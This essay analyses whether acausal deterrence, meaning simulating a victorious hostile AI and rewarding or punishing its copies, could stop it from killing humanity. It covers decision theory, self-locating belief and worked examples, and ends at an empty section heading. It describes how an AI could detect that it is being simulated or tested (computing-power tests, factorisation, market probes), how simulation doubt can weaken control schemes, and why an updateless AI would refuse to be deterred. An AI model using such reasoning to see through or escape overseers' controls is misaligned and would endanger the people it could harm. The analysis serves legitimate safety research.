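# Why acausal deterrence might fail to bind an AI: the decision-theoretic objections

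## What is acausal deterrence of an AI, and what would it need to work?

Acausal deterrence means influencing an agent through what others would do to its copies, simulations or predicted counterparts, with no causal contact between the parties. Since 2007, writers on AI safety have discussed it with one case in mind, an AI that has already taken over and whose goals are incompatible with human survival. Nobody in its world can switch it off or overpower it, and the people it is about to kill have nothing to bargain with.

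Any pressure on such an AI would have to come from outside its own history. Suppose that in another possible history, humans build an AI that shares their aims and come to control enormous resources. They could use a small part of those resources to simulate the hostile AI at the moment of its victory, along with a simulated humanity, and then treat each copy of the AI according to how it treats the simulated humans. If the copies cannot tell that they are copies, the AI that really won cannot tell that it isn't one of them, so it might spare the humans as a precaution. This deterrence is called "acausal" because the humans who run the simulations cannot send anything to the AI that really won, which belongs to a different history.

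An AI that stands to control galaxies gives up very little by leaving the Earth alone, so even a slight worry about being a simulated copy might seem enough to protect the people on it. Whether that worry would change what the AI does depends on how it makes decisions and on whether it could be wrong about living in base reality, the world that isn't a simulation.

### From Nelson's promise to anthropic capture

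Rolf Nelson set out the idea in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, calls this the first mention he knows of. Nelson asked readers to imagine two futures. In one, humans invent a friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In the other, someone accidentally releases a rogue AI whose only goal is to carry out a calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. It has absorbed the internet and invented self-replicating nanobots, and it is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which will kill everyone as a side effect. What could a person in 2007 do about the rogue AI if nothing they did could make its arrival less likely?

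Nelson responded with a public promise. If the friendly AI arrived, he would ask it in about 2050 to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same beliefs, goals and observations, and to run the copy until it believed it was about to destroy mankind. If the copy went ahead, Nelson would shut it down before it could compute C. If it instead rewrote its own code to become friendly, he would let it finish computing C by some harmless method. The rogue AI of 2040 would have read the promise along with the rest of the internet, and could not reliably tell whether it was the original or the copy.

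Nelson also made a more ambitious, second-order promise. He would ask the friendly AI which of the promises he could have made in 2007 would have worked best on a rogue AI, and then act as though he had made that one. This would leave the design of the deterrent to a mind far better at it than his own.

In *Message to Any Future AI*, a text addressed to future AI systems, Turchin (2021) retells the scheme and sees a weakness in it, because the rogue AI may not believe that a friendly AI will exist, that the friendly AI will be able to model the rogue one, or that Nelson will have access to the friendly AI in 2050. Nelson's access matters least, since anyone with enough resources could run the copies in his place, but the other two doubts are harder to remove.

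Nelson soon found that the philosopher Adam Elga had explored the idea before him. Nelson's blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) pointed to a 2004 paper by Elga about a human villain, Dr. Evil, who is out of everyone's reach until he learns that his enemies have made a perfect duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil ought to surrender, but admitted that this left him uneasy. Nelson guessed that Elga would not surrender in Dr. Evil's place.

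The best-known name for the idea, "anthropic capture", comes from a short box in the chapter on controlling an AI in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A captured AI thinks it may be in a simulation, so it tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward. Bostrom groups this with incentive methods, which restrain an AI by arranging its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Another method in the group uses an AI whose goal is to obtain cryptographic tokens, strings of numbers that its human overseers hold and can destroy. According to a commentary on the chapter from IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of technology, Bostrom thought this scheme might be less feasible if the AI is unsure whether it lives in a simulation. The doubt that Nelson hoped to exploit can therefore also weaken a control method, because an AI that suspects its overseers are simulated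 has less reason to work for their tokens.

Some related proposals drop the promise and rely only on shaping the AI's beliefs. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes "Simulation Theology", a worldview for AI systems in which reality is a simulation. The proposal draws on forensic psychology, where, according to Habdank, belief in constant monitoring and certain consequences reduces antisocial behaviour among psychopaths. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* (If Anyone Builds It), from the online companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, discusses and rejects a plan to train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this until it can no longer be sure that any release is into the real world. Nelson's scheme has an advantage over both. If somebody really would run the copies, the AI is right to be unsure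 whether it is in a simulation, and more intelligence will not remove that doubt, as it might remove a belief that rests only on training.

### Punishment and reward

Nelson spoke of deterrence, but his promise combined a penalty with a reward. A copy of the AI would get to complete its calculation if it relented and would lose the calculation if it attacked. Later writers separate the two. In the punishment version, humans run simulations in which a copy of the AI ends up worse off if it harms the humans in its simulated world. In the reward version, they reward the copies that spare humans and do little or nothing to the rest. Matolcsi, for example, would give real planets as the reward.

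An AI that only compares the consequences of its options has no reason to treat a penalty differently from a payment. It considers only the difference between what a copy gets for sparing the humans and what it gets for harming them, and either can create that difference. But if the humans use penalties, the AI may well prefer that they had never thought of simulating it, whereas it has no such complaint if they use payments. An agent that considers which practices its responses encourage could therefore defy the punisher and still take the payment.

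### Newcomb's problem and the theories of decision

Philosophers test theories of rational choice on Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A powerful predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

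Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. When the agent chooses, the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and the choice can't change that. If the agent thinks the million is there with probability *p*, the opaque box alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and both boxes together are worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. CDT therefore recommends taking both, whatever the value of *p*. Its defenders know that people who reason this way mostly go home with $1,000. They reply that the predictor rewards people it expects to choose irrationally, and that this is no reason to take only one box once the contents are fixed.

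Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news, counting what the act indicates about things it does not cause. Taking one box indicates that the predictor foresaw it and put the million in. With a perfect predictor, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time. One box then yields 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000 on average, and both boxes yield 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000. By the same arithmetic, EDT recommends taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

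One can also evaluate a whole policy, meaning a rule that gives an act for every situation the agent might face. The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value before the agent learns which situation it is in. In Newcomb's problem that policy is to take one box, so CDT does badly by this standard. A CDT agent would bind itself to taking one box if it could do so before the predictor made its forecast and the binding would influence that forecast. Afterwards it has no reason to. Cooper and colleagues point out that the agent may never get the chance to bind itself in time. If the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, no later commitment can affect the forecast, and CDT recommends taking both boxes at every point in the agent's life.

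An agent using updateless decision theory chooses the policy that looked best ex ante, before it observed anything, and follows that policy whatever it observes. The theory differs from EDT in a variant of the puzzle where both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 even when the million is visible. If an EDT agent sees the million, it now takes both boxes, because its choice gives it no further evidence about a box whose contents it can see. An updateless agent takes only the box with the million, because an agent with a policy of taking both would most likely have found the million missing. An AI that is certain it has won in base reality is in the same position as an agent that can see the million.

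Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, is one of the logical decision theories (LDT). An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast and the agent's choice both depend on that output, so the agent takes one box. Such theories are attractive because agents who follow them get the million without treating every correlation as a reason to act. Suppose that a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and that smoking itself is harmless. Abstaining would be evidence that one lacks the gene, so critics of EDT charge that it recommends giving up a harmless pleasure. FDT does not recommend this, because the gene does not depend on the output of the smoker's reasoning.

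The predictor might make its forecast by simulating the agent. In that case, the agent facing the boxes should wonder whether it is the real chooser or the simulated one. It needs a self-locating credence, the probability an agent gives to being one particular copy of itself. Cooper and colleagues distinguish this reasoning from functional reasoning. An agent that may be the simulation influences either the forecast or the real choice, and doesn't know which, while a functional agent regards itself as influencing both together. Nelson's rogue AI is also uncertain which copy it is, but in its case the human race takes the place of the $1,000.

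### Four conditions

For an AI to spare humans on account of what would happen to its copies, four things have to be true.

1. The AI gives weight to the possibility that it is a simulation, or that someone is predicting it.
2. Its choice counts, by its own lights, as affecting the outcome.
3. The deterrer would follow through.
4. The AI acts on reasoning of this kind at all.

The most direct objection is that the AI will know it is not in a simulation. If Anyone Builds It makes this objection and notes that present systems can already tell, in many circumstances, when someone is testing them. This is a serious problem for simulations that today's developers could build. It is less serious for the simulators Nelson had in mind, who would have a friendly superintelligence to help them and would need to fool the rogue AI only until it made its decision. But the AI might also dismiss the possibility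 that it is simulated without examining any evidence. In 2007 Nelson listed things that could make an AI "deterrence-proof", and several are relevant here. The AI's logic might depart from sound probabilistic reasoning and reject the simulation hypothesis. Its makers, confident that their own world is real, might program that belief in as an axiom. An AI that follows EDT might create many simulated copies of itself. Nelson did not explain this last worry, but presumably, if the AI's own copies face the same choice without any penalty, it can suppose that it is probably one of them, and the copies simulated by humans then matter less to its decision.

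An AI might grant that simulations of it exist and still see no connection between them and its own choice. If it follows CDT and believes it is in base reality, then sparing the humans means giving something up without causing any benefit to a copy. The AI then doesn't see its choice as affecting the outcome, as deterrence requires. This objection from causal reasoning is weaker the more the AI thinks it may itself be the copy. The AI's goals matter as well as its decision theory. Nelson's list includes an AI whose goals refer explicitly to things outside any simulation. Such an AI would not care what became of its simulated world, so simulators could influence it only with something in their own world.

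The humans would have difficulty following through. Once they have won, nothing they do to a simulated AI can rescue anyone in a history where they lost. They would be using resources to honour a promise when it is too late to do any good, which puts them in much the same position as the agent in front of the boxes. The objection that an updateless AI would refuse threats also bears on this requirement. On this objection, the AI takes the simulations seriously and regards its choice as affecting them, but its policy of refusing also affects whether anyone bothers to punish it. A deterrer who foresees the refusal would gain nothing by running punishing simulations, and so wouldn't run them. The exception is a committed punisher, who punishes even an agent it knows will never give in.

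The AI may also not decide in any of these ways. Developers train a learned system rather than writing a decision theory into it, so its behaviour may follow no clean theory. This objection from training challenges the requirement that the AI act on such reasoning. Nelson had simpler failures in mind. The AI might destroy the world before considering the simulation hypothesis. It might have come from an evolutionary process that favoured acting as though simulations did not exist, because that is usually practical. Or it might have an explicit goal of never letting anyone manipulate it through reward or punishment, even if that set back its other goals.

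Nelson regarded an AI that neglects the simulation hypothesis, whether from haste, bad logic or a built-in axiom, as irrational in the sense that AIs in its situation would, on average, achieve their goals better if they accepted that they might be simulated. This is an ex ante standard of rationality, which a defender of CDT need not accept. An irrational AI would still be just as deadly. Nelson thought deterrence was unlikely to work but might still be worth attempting given the stakes.

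### A numerical example

Suppose humans have a 0.1 chance of winning. If they win, they run 9 simulations of the AI that would otherwise have defeated them, and the AI in each simulation can't tell it from a real takeover. If they lose, there is one real AI, and it has to give up 1 planet to spare them.

| | Humans win | Humans lose |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, as judged beforehand | 0.1 | 0.9 |
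| Copies of the AI that face the choice | 9, all simulated | 1, in base reality |
| What sparing the humans brings about | The simulators treat that copy better than one that harms humans | The AI gives up 1 planet |

The AI's utility is linear in planets. Its thousandth planet is worth as much to it as its first, and a one-in-ten chance of ten planets is worth exactly as much as one planet for certain. This makes it harder to deter than Nelson's AI, which wanted 400 decimal places of a calculation and would lose little by giving up a planet once it had them.

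The AI also values real planets and not simulated ones, even when it is itself a simulated copy. A copy therefore loses nothing by sparing its simulated humans, and switching it off does not in itself punish it. The humans have to reward or punish it in base reality, by giving it real planets to use or by making real planets worse by its values.

The 0.1 is the probability that humans win, not the AI's credence that it is simulated. To derive that credence from the 0.1, the AI needs a rule for self-locating belief. Thirding gives more weight to worlds with more copies of the AI, so the nine simulations raise its credence that it is in one, but under halfing they do not. The size of the reward or punishment is unspecified here because the decision theories disagree about how large it would have to be and whether any size would work.

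## Does an AI that counts only causal effects ignore these incentives?

Suppose that in histories where humans win, they never run a copy of the AI. They only forecast whether it would have spared them, and set planets aside for its goals if the forecast is favourable. In another history, the AI has just defeated humanity and is certain that it has. It follows CDT, so it compares what its options would cause. Let *K* be the number of planets it expects the victorious humans to have set aside for it. If it spares the humans, its goals are served by *K* − 1 planets on top of whatever else it controls, because it gives one up. If it kills them, the figure is *K*. Sparing them therefore leaves it one planet worse off, whatever the value of *K*. Even an offer a million times larger would raise *K* equally for both options.

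A CDT agent can believe that the deterrer is sincere and accurate, and that humans elsewhere reward exactly those AIs that show mercy. It still has no reason to show mercy, because nothing it does now can affect those humans. A CDT agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

The usual reply is that the humans can create a causal incentive, without changing how the AI reasons, by actually running copies that can't tell they are copies. The AI facing the choice may then be a copy, in which case its act does cause the reward, because the simulators watch what it does and reward it accordingly. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts that reward like any other effect. As a participant in the online discussion *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* wrote, "even with CDT you can get sim-based trade". The arrangement is acausal only for the AI that really won, which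 spares its humans although nobody will ever reward it.

Another participant in that discussion doubts that anyone can be confident about acausal trade, because nobody has a formal decision theory that implies such trade and has no serious flaws. The simulation reply avoids this doubt because it requires no decision theory beyond CDT, but it does require working out how confident the AI should be that it is a copy.

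The CDT objection is also why Matolcsi wants humans to run simulations. In the comments below *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he grants that an updateless AI would respond just as well to a single prediction with a very large reward attached. But he sees a decent chance that the first AI to take over will reason more like CDT, as he thinks humans commonly do, and running the simulations would take few resources compared with the rewards. A commenter disputes the comparison with humans, arguing that people do not respond to threats the way a CDT agent would.

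### How confident should the AI be that it is a copy?

Philosophers approach this through the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga made well known in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Halfers say one half, because she already knew she would wake at least once and so has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders say one third, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of her wakings would follow heads.

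The AI's situation has the same structure, with a human victory in place of tails. At least one copy of the AI was going to face this choice whoever won, so a halfer leaves its credence in a human victory at 0.1 and divides that evenly among the nine simulated copies. A thirder counts the copies it expects, which are 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 simulated ones and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 real ones, so its credence that it is in a simulation is 0.5.

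Elga's Dr. Evil case doesn't help us choose between the rules. Dr. Evil knows that his one duplicate exists, and halfers and thirders both divide their credence evenly among copies that share a world, so under either rule he should assign a probability of one half to being the duplicate. The AI's copies, however, exist only if humans won, so one can agree with Elga that Dr. Evil should surrender and still think that the AI has little to worry about.

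The halfer's figure also depends on only one of the two histories being real. If both are real, perhaps as branches of a quantum multiverse, then all the copies exist and a halfer has some reason to count them as Dr. Evil would. However, Matolcsi notes that counting copies may not be valid in an infinite universe, where people speak of the relative "measure" of different situations instead.

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) tries to resolve such problems by finding the correct decision without first calculating a probability. He complains that people often leave the decision in the Sleeping Beauty problem underspecified. The same credence can support different choices, depending on what the agent thinks it is deciding, and the numerical example shows how much this matters.

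### A reward of two planets

Suppose the simulators give 2 real planets to each copy that spares its simulated humans and nothing to a copy that kills them. The table shows how many planets the AI expects to gain by sparing the humans rather than killing them.

| How the AI decides | Credence that it is a copy | Calculation | Net gain from sparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 | +0.5 |
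| CDT with halfing | 0.1 | 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 | −0.7 |
| EDT with halfing | 0.1 | 0.1 × 18 − 0.9 × 1 | +0.9 |
| Ex ante policy | not needed | 0.1 × 18 − 0.9 × 1 | +0.9 |
| EDT with thirding | 0.5 | 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 1 | +8.5 |
| CDT, prediction without simulation | 0 | 0 − 1 | −1 |

A CDT agent that may be a copy counts only its own reward, because its act has no effect on the other eight copies. It spares the humans if its credence in being a copy is greater than the loss from sparing them divided by the sum of that loss and the reward, which here is 1/(1 + 2), or one third. The thirder's credence of 0.5 is above that threshold, and the halfer's 0.1 is well below it. The simulators would have to offer each copy more than 9 planets to get the halfer to spare the humans.

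An EDT agent counts its choice as evidence about every copy, since they all reason the same way. If it spares its humans, it expects all nine copies to do the same, and their rewards add up to 18 planets. With halfing, this leads to the same calculation as judging the policy before anyone knows who has won, when sparing humans has a 0.1 chance of earning 18 planets and a 0.9 chance of losing one.

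The figure of +8.5 comes from counting the copies twice. Thirding raises the AI's credence in a human victory from 0.1 to 0.5 because there would be nine copies, and EDT then multiplies the reward by nine. This double counting can lead the AI to make a bad choice. If the simulators offered only 0.2 planets per copy, an agent that combined EDT with thirding would expect to gain 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.4 planets by sparing the humans. Judged in advance, that policy loses 0.72 planets on average. Such an agent would be easy to deter, but anyone else who could simulate it could also easily exploit it.

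CDT with thirding gives a smaller number than the ex ante calculation, but the two never disagree about what to do. Let *p* be the chance that humans win, *n* the number of simulations, *r* the reward per copy and *c* the cost of sparing the humans in base reality. The thirder's credence that it is a copy is *pn*/(*pn* + 1 − *p*), so its expected gain from sparing is

(*pnr* − (1 − *p*)*c*) / (*pn* + 1 − *p*).

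The numerator is the ex ante gain, and the denominator is the expected number of copies, real and simulated. In the example, the fraction is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5. Since the denominator is always positive, the thirder spares the humans exactly when the ex ante policy is to spare them. On this test, nine copies at 2 planets each are as good as one copy at 18.

The figures are the same for a penalty of 2 planets on each copy that kills its humans, so the CDT objection and the reply to it apply to both punishment and reward.

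### Treating a prediction as a simulation

Cooper and colleagues examine how far this agreement between CDT and the ex ante policy extends. They begin with Newcomb's problem and suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the real chooser or a simulation that the predictor runs. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in that box. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, and CDT recommends it.

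They can model a less reliable predictor, such as one that is right 75% of the time, in a similar way by having the predictor toss a coin. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent takes one box. An agent that takes one box finds the million with probability 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. This is Sleeping Beauty again, because the agent chooses once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. A thirder's credence that it is the simulation is 1/3, and a halfer's is 1/4. One-boxing raises the thirder's expected payoff by about $332,667 and the halfer's by $249,250.

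Halfers and thirders agree about Newcomb's problem because the stakes are lopsided. With a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other, a CDT agent takes one box if its credence that it is being simulated is above 1 in 1,001. An AI that values planets linearly has no such margin unless the simulators offer it much more than it gives up for the humans. Newcomb's problem therefore makes the simulation reply look more secure than it is.

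Cooper and colleagues also suggest that a predictor may not need to run a literal simulation. Perhaps whether an agent might be some entity should depend only on how that entity behaves or functions. An agent should then treat a forecast that is certain to match its actions as if it were an exact copy of itself. This would change the last row of the table, since a CDT agent facing only a prediction could suppose that it was the prediction. But the suggestion is tentative, and CDT does not require an agent to accept it. An AI with a rich stream of observations might reasonably deny that it could be a line of reasoning in somebody else's mind, so a deterrer who wants to influence a CDT agent would do better to run simulations of it.

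The approach can cover cases where two agents' decisions are less closely linked than those of exact copies. In one of their examples, the identical twins Dorothea and Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to stay silent or testify against the other. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and faces the decision twice, and she counts as having stayed silent only if she does so both times. Dorothea believes that her own probability of staying silent is evidence about Theodora's, though the two are not equal. In one version, Theodora behaves exactly as if, at each waking, she simulated Dorothea three times and did what the majority did with probability 5/6. Dorothea can therefore reason as though those simulations were real. Three simulations at each of two wakings would make six simulated Dorotheas alongside the actual one, so by thirding she gives a credence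 of 6/7 to being in a simulation.

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that, when the world depends on an agent only through exact copies of it, an ex ante optimal policy is always compatible with CDT if the agent forms its beliefs by generalised thirding. This rule makes the agent's credence in being at any point proportional to the expected number of copies at that point. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and other agents that respond to the agent's policy in more complicated ways, provided that the response is smooth. Their extended rule gives more weight to points where events respond strongly to small changes in the agent's policy.

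The result holds because the causal gain that a thirder following CDT calculates from switching to some act at this one point is proportional to the rate at which the ex ante value of its policy would change if the policy shifted slightly towards that act. If the policy is already the best available, no small shift improves it, so the agent finds no causal reason to do anything else.

### Why compatibility is not a recommendation

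Here, calling a policy "compatible" with CDT means only that an agent who expects to follow it at every point cannot do better by departing from it once. More than one policy can meet that condition.

Dorothea has three such policies: testify for certain, stay silent with a probability of about 0.36, or stay silent with a probability of about 0.88. On the payoffs that Cooper and colleagues assign, these are worth roughly 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19 to her when judged in advance. The third is the best policy she could have and the second is the worst. Yet if she expects to follow the second, CDT gives her no reason to abandon it, so CDT can sustain bad policies as well as the good ones covered by the theorem.

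In the planets example this makes no difference, because the simulators reward each copy for its own conduct and sparing is better whatever the other copies do. Suppose instead that they give a single reward of 18 planets if all nine copies spare their humans, and nothing otherwise. A CDT agent with thirding that expects its copies to spare their humans calculates a gain of 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 1 = 8.5 planets from sparing. If it expects them to kill, it calculates a loss of 0.5 planets, because sparing alone brings no reward in a simulation and gives up a planet in base reality. Either expectation leads the copies to act in the way that makes it true. Mercy is clearly better when judged ex ante, but a CDT agent could settle into killing and keep doing so. Simulators who expect to face CDT agents should therefore reward each copy separately.

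The theorem also fails when the dependence is discontinuous, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the agent's policy can produce a jump in what others do. Cooper and colleagues construct such a problem, in which the only ex ante optimal policy is incompatible with CDT under any reasonable theory of self-locating belief. They count a theory as reasonable if it gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, and none to situations that have no chance of arising.

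A deterrer could easily create a jump by reading the AI's code and paying only if the probability of killing is exactly zero. An AI with a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing would then get nothing, though no practical number of test runs could distinguish it from one that would never kill. The theorem guarantees nothing about a CDT agent in that position. Paying individual copies for what they do creates no such jump, so the mathematics supports running simulations more than inspecting code.

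### What happens when the AI finds out where it is

The argument so far depends on the AI being uncertain whether it is in a simulation, and it can look for evidence. Suppose it devises a test that base reality always passes and a simulated world passes with probability *e*. A thirder that starts at 0.5 and sees its world pass will lower its credence in being a copy to *e*/(1 + *e*). With a reward of 2 planets, it needs a credence above one third, so it will keep sparing the humans only if *e* is more than one half. Once it is certain that it is in base reality, only the bottom row of the table applies, and sparing the humans loses it one planet.

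Cooper and colleagues raise the same problem with two prisoners who reason identically but wear shoes of different colours. A prisoner who can tell from her shoes which one she is knows she isn't the other, so CDT gives her no reason to cooperate, even though the other will still choose as she does. The paper deals with this by letting an agent give credence to being somewhere its observations would normally rule out, if what happens there depends on its policy. That preserves the mathematical result, but an AI that follows CDT and updates on evidence in the ordinary way won't think it might be a copy once it has seen proof that it isn't.

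Soares objects to the plan to release an AI through ever larger simulations, arguing that a capable AI would find such proof. He says reality would be the first of these worlds to contain far more computing power than the AI itself. The AI could check this by running physical experiments that would take a lot of computing power to fake, such as experiments on fluid flow. Reality would also be the first world large enough to contain a plausible account of how the AI and its makers came to exist.

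The prime factors of an enormous number are hard to find but easy to check, so if the AI asks for them and gets them, it can multiply them together and confirm that somebody has a great deal of computing power. Simulators might try to plant a false memory of success. Soares suggests that a suspicious AI could use the factors in many of its later thoughts and actions, so that false ones would cause widespread errors. The AI could also test how the world responds to its actions. If it makes brilliant trades on a stock market and a billion human-like trades follow, a simulator without a population of human minds would struggle to invent them.

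Like Nelson, Matolcsi relies on simulators with superintelligent help, but his would also control much of the universe. The tests based on computing power are much weaker against such simulators. A correct factorisation shows that a powerful computer exists somewhere, but the AI's whole world might be running on that computer. If a software simulation weren't convincing enough, Matolcsi suggests that the simulators could use physical planets with false stars overhead, let life evolve there and build an AI, and watch with tiny robots. Experiments on fluids would then give real results because the fluids would be real. He adds that simulators could interfere with the AI's senses and even its thinking, and that the AI can't know what physics or kinds of computer exist outside its world.

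Matolcsi has the better argument on whether a newly victorious AI could tell if it was in a simulation. Soares's tests work against simulators who are short of resources, and these simulators would not be. But Soares has another argument that doesn't depend on any experiment. The humans who win don't know which AI would have beaten them in other histories, so they have to choose which AIs to simulate from an immense range. If it takes *N* bits to pick one out, any particular AI has roughly a 1 in 2^*N* chance of being picked. Soares concludes that unless the humans run exponentially many simulations, each AI that finds itself in an orderly universe should be nearly certain that it is real.

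Matolcsi replies that the AI is just as ignorant as the simulators. It could not have worked out from first principles that its planet would have Earth's gravity or that its maker would have a particular name. It should find these details equally surprising whether it is real or simulated, so they should not change its credence that it is in a simulation. If humans win half the time and run two simulations whenever they do, he says the AI should assign a probability of 2/3 to being in one. Soares answers that an AI is entitled to look for the simplest explanation of what it sees, and that a single history unfolding from the Big Bang is simpler than one with a simulator's choice added.

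Neither Soares nor Matolcsi has refuted the other. The numerical example assumes Matolcsi is right, since the humans in it simulate exactly the AI that would have defeated them. If Soares is right, the thirder's 0.5 would shrink to almost zero, and so would the expected value of any reward the humans could offer.

Even if Matolcsi is right about the start, the AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation won't last. He expects it to become more confident that it is in base reality as it spreads through space, because simulators would have less reason to maintain such a large world. A CDT agent that had spared the humans only because it might be a copy could then go back and kill them.

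### Binding itself before it looks

For this reason, good behaviour alone does not earn the reward in Matolcsi's proposal. The AI must also modify its own code so that it will never harm the humans and will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it is intelligent or well informed enough to expect to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it starts investigating first, it gets no planets. For Matolcsi, investigating would include building successors that might see through the deception, colonising space on a large scale, and running computations chosen to use a lot of the simulators' computing power.

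The figures below show whether a CDT agent has any reason to comply. They give the thirder's gain in planets compared with killing the humans at once, assuming it has a credence of 0.5 and the available test is perfect.

| What the AI does | If it is a copy | If it is in base reality | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds itself without testing | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Tests first, with no penalty for testing | +2 | 0 | +1 |
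| Tests first and forfeits the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the AI could test whether it was in a simulation without penalty, it would do so. It would then spare the humans only where that earns a reward, and the real humans would die. The rule against testing removes that option, so the AI does best by binding itself. This follows from ordinary causal reasoning, because if the AI is in a simulation, modifying itself causes the simulators to reward it. The agent whose DNA the predictor read at birth, by contrast, has no useful commitment left to make. The AI also doesn't have to rewrite its whole decision theory, since a single constraint on how it treats the humans is enough.

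One commenter on Matolcsi's proposal finds such self-binding puzzling for an agent that cares only about the real world and believes there is only one. The later self knows more about which world is real, so the commenter asks why the earlier self should overrule it. Another replies with a well-known case in which a driver will take a stranded traveller from the desert to town only if he predicts that the traveller will pay on arrival. Once in town, the traveller would do better not to pay, but someone who wouldn't pay would have been left in the desert. The earlier and later selves agree about the facts and want the same things, but the later one already has the benefit of the commitment, or has learned that there was none to be had, and would now prefer not to keep it.

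The AI's earlier self also makes no mistake by binding a better-informed successor, because it is accepting a bet at favourable odds that is available only to an agent that has not yet looked. But a CDT agent with halfing would turn the bet down. It would expect to lose 0.7 planets by binding itself, and would prefer to kill the humans. Requiring the AI to modify itself does not reduce the disagreement between the two rules for self-locating belief.

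An AI would also need time to bind itself. Matolcsi concedes that to constrain its future self and its successors, it would more or less have to solve the alignment problem, the problem of giving a mind reliable goals. He would let it take as long as it needed, but it could not colonise space in the meantime without breaking the rule against testing. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. To an AI whose utility is linear, three galaxies are worth vastly more than the one planet in the example. Matolcsi replies that they are only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, and that the simulators could offer the AI more than it would lose by waiting. He also thinks a careful AI would want to solve the alignment problem before building successors anyway, in which case little of the delay would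 be due to the humans.

A harder problem is that an AI can gather evidence without setting out to test anything. During training, and while it plans and carries out its takeover, it may learn things that bear on whether its world is real. The rule against testing can discourage a deliberate experiment, but it can't make the AI forget what it already knows. If the AI's credence in being a copy has fallen below one third by the time it first considers the offer, it should refuse 2 planets under CDT, and the threat of losing a reward it doesn't expect to receive gives it no reason to hold back.

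## Why would an updateless agent refuse to be deterred?

The calculations for a CDT agent assumed that humans who won would run the nine simulations, so the AI only had to work out whether it might be in one. But those humans can decide whether the simulations are worth running, and they may first ask how the AI would respond. When an updateless agent compares policies, it therefore also considers how likely each one is to get it simulated. It may find that the best protection against punishment is to be an agent that punishment doesn't influence.

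Soares made this argument in 2022 about agents that follow a logical decision theory (LDT), including updateless ones. He was arguing against the hope that such agents, which cooperate with each other in puzzles where CDT agents don't, would be just as cooperative with humans. He thinks they cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want. If somebody fills the opaque box in Newcomb's problem without trying to predict the agent's choice, an LDT agent takes both boxes. It also defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock "cooperates" whatever the agent does.

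### The argument for refusing

Soares imagines humans who survive in a small fraction of histories and use their resources to run a great many copies of an AI that cares only about its own reward signal. Copies that betray their humans get no reward. He calls this a threat because the humans would be spending resources to make the AI worse off so that it changes its behavior. Others dispute whether simulations that punish an AI are threats.

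People usually make a threat because they expect it to work. Once the AI has refused, carrying out the threat only leaves them worse off. So if the AI's policy is to refuse, and the humans can tell, they have no reason to run the punishing simulations. As Soares describes the choice, an AI that gives in attracts the threat and ends up with many copies that get half the available reward on average, while an AI that refuses very probably ends up as a single copy with all of it.

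The humans might insist that they would punish the copies anyway. Soares replies that they would then have to spend the resources even after seeing that the AI definitely refuses. Deterrers who would do this are committed punishers, but humans who favour the threat because it might work would presumably drop it once they learned that it won't.

An AI could refuse ordinary threats but give in to committed punishers, but then everyone else would have a reason to become one. Soares expects that other agents would disable their own judgement, so that they no longer cared whether a threat was working, and hide the evidence that they had done so on purpose. The AI couldn't distinguish them from agents who had always been that way. He concludes that the AI should refuse committed punishers as well, and accept the loss if it meets one that was always that way.

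Soares also replies briefly to the case of humans who would carry out the threat because they reason badly. He says their actions then don't depend on whether the AI gives in, so it might as well ignore them. This is true of someone who would punish the AI whatever it did, but not of a committed punisher, who leaves alone an AI that spares its humans. The AI can avoid that punishment by giving in. Soares addresses this case only in an aside about creatures who turn against an AI that hasn't helped them, for reasons unrelated to whether doing so works. There he says only that it isn't clear the AI would give in.

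### Nine copies and a penalty of two planets

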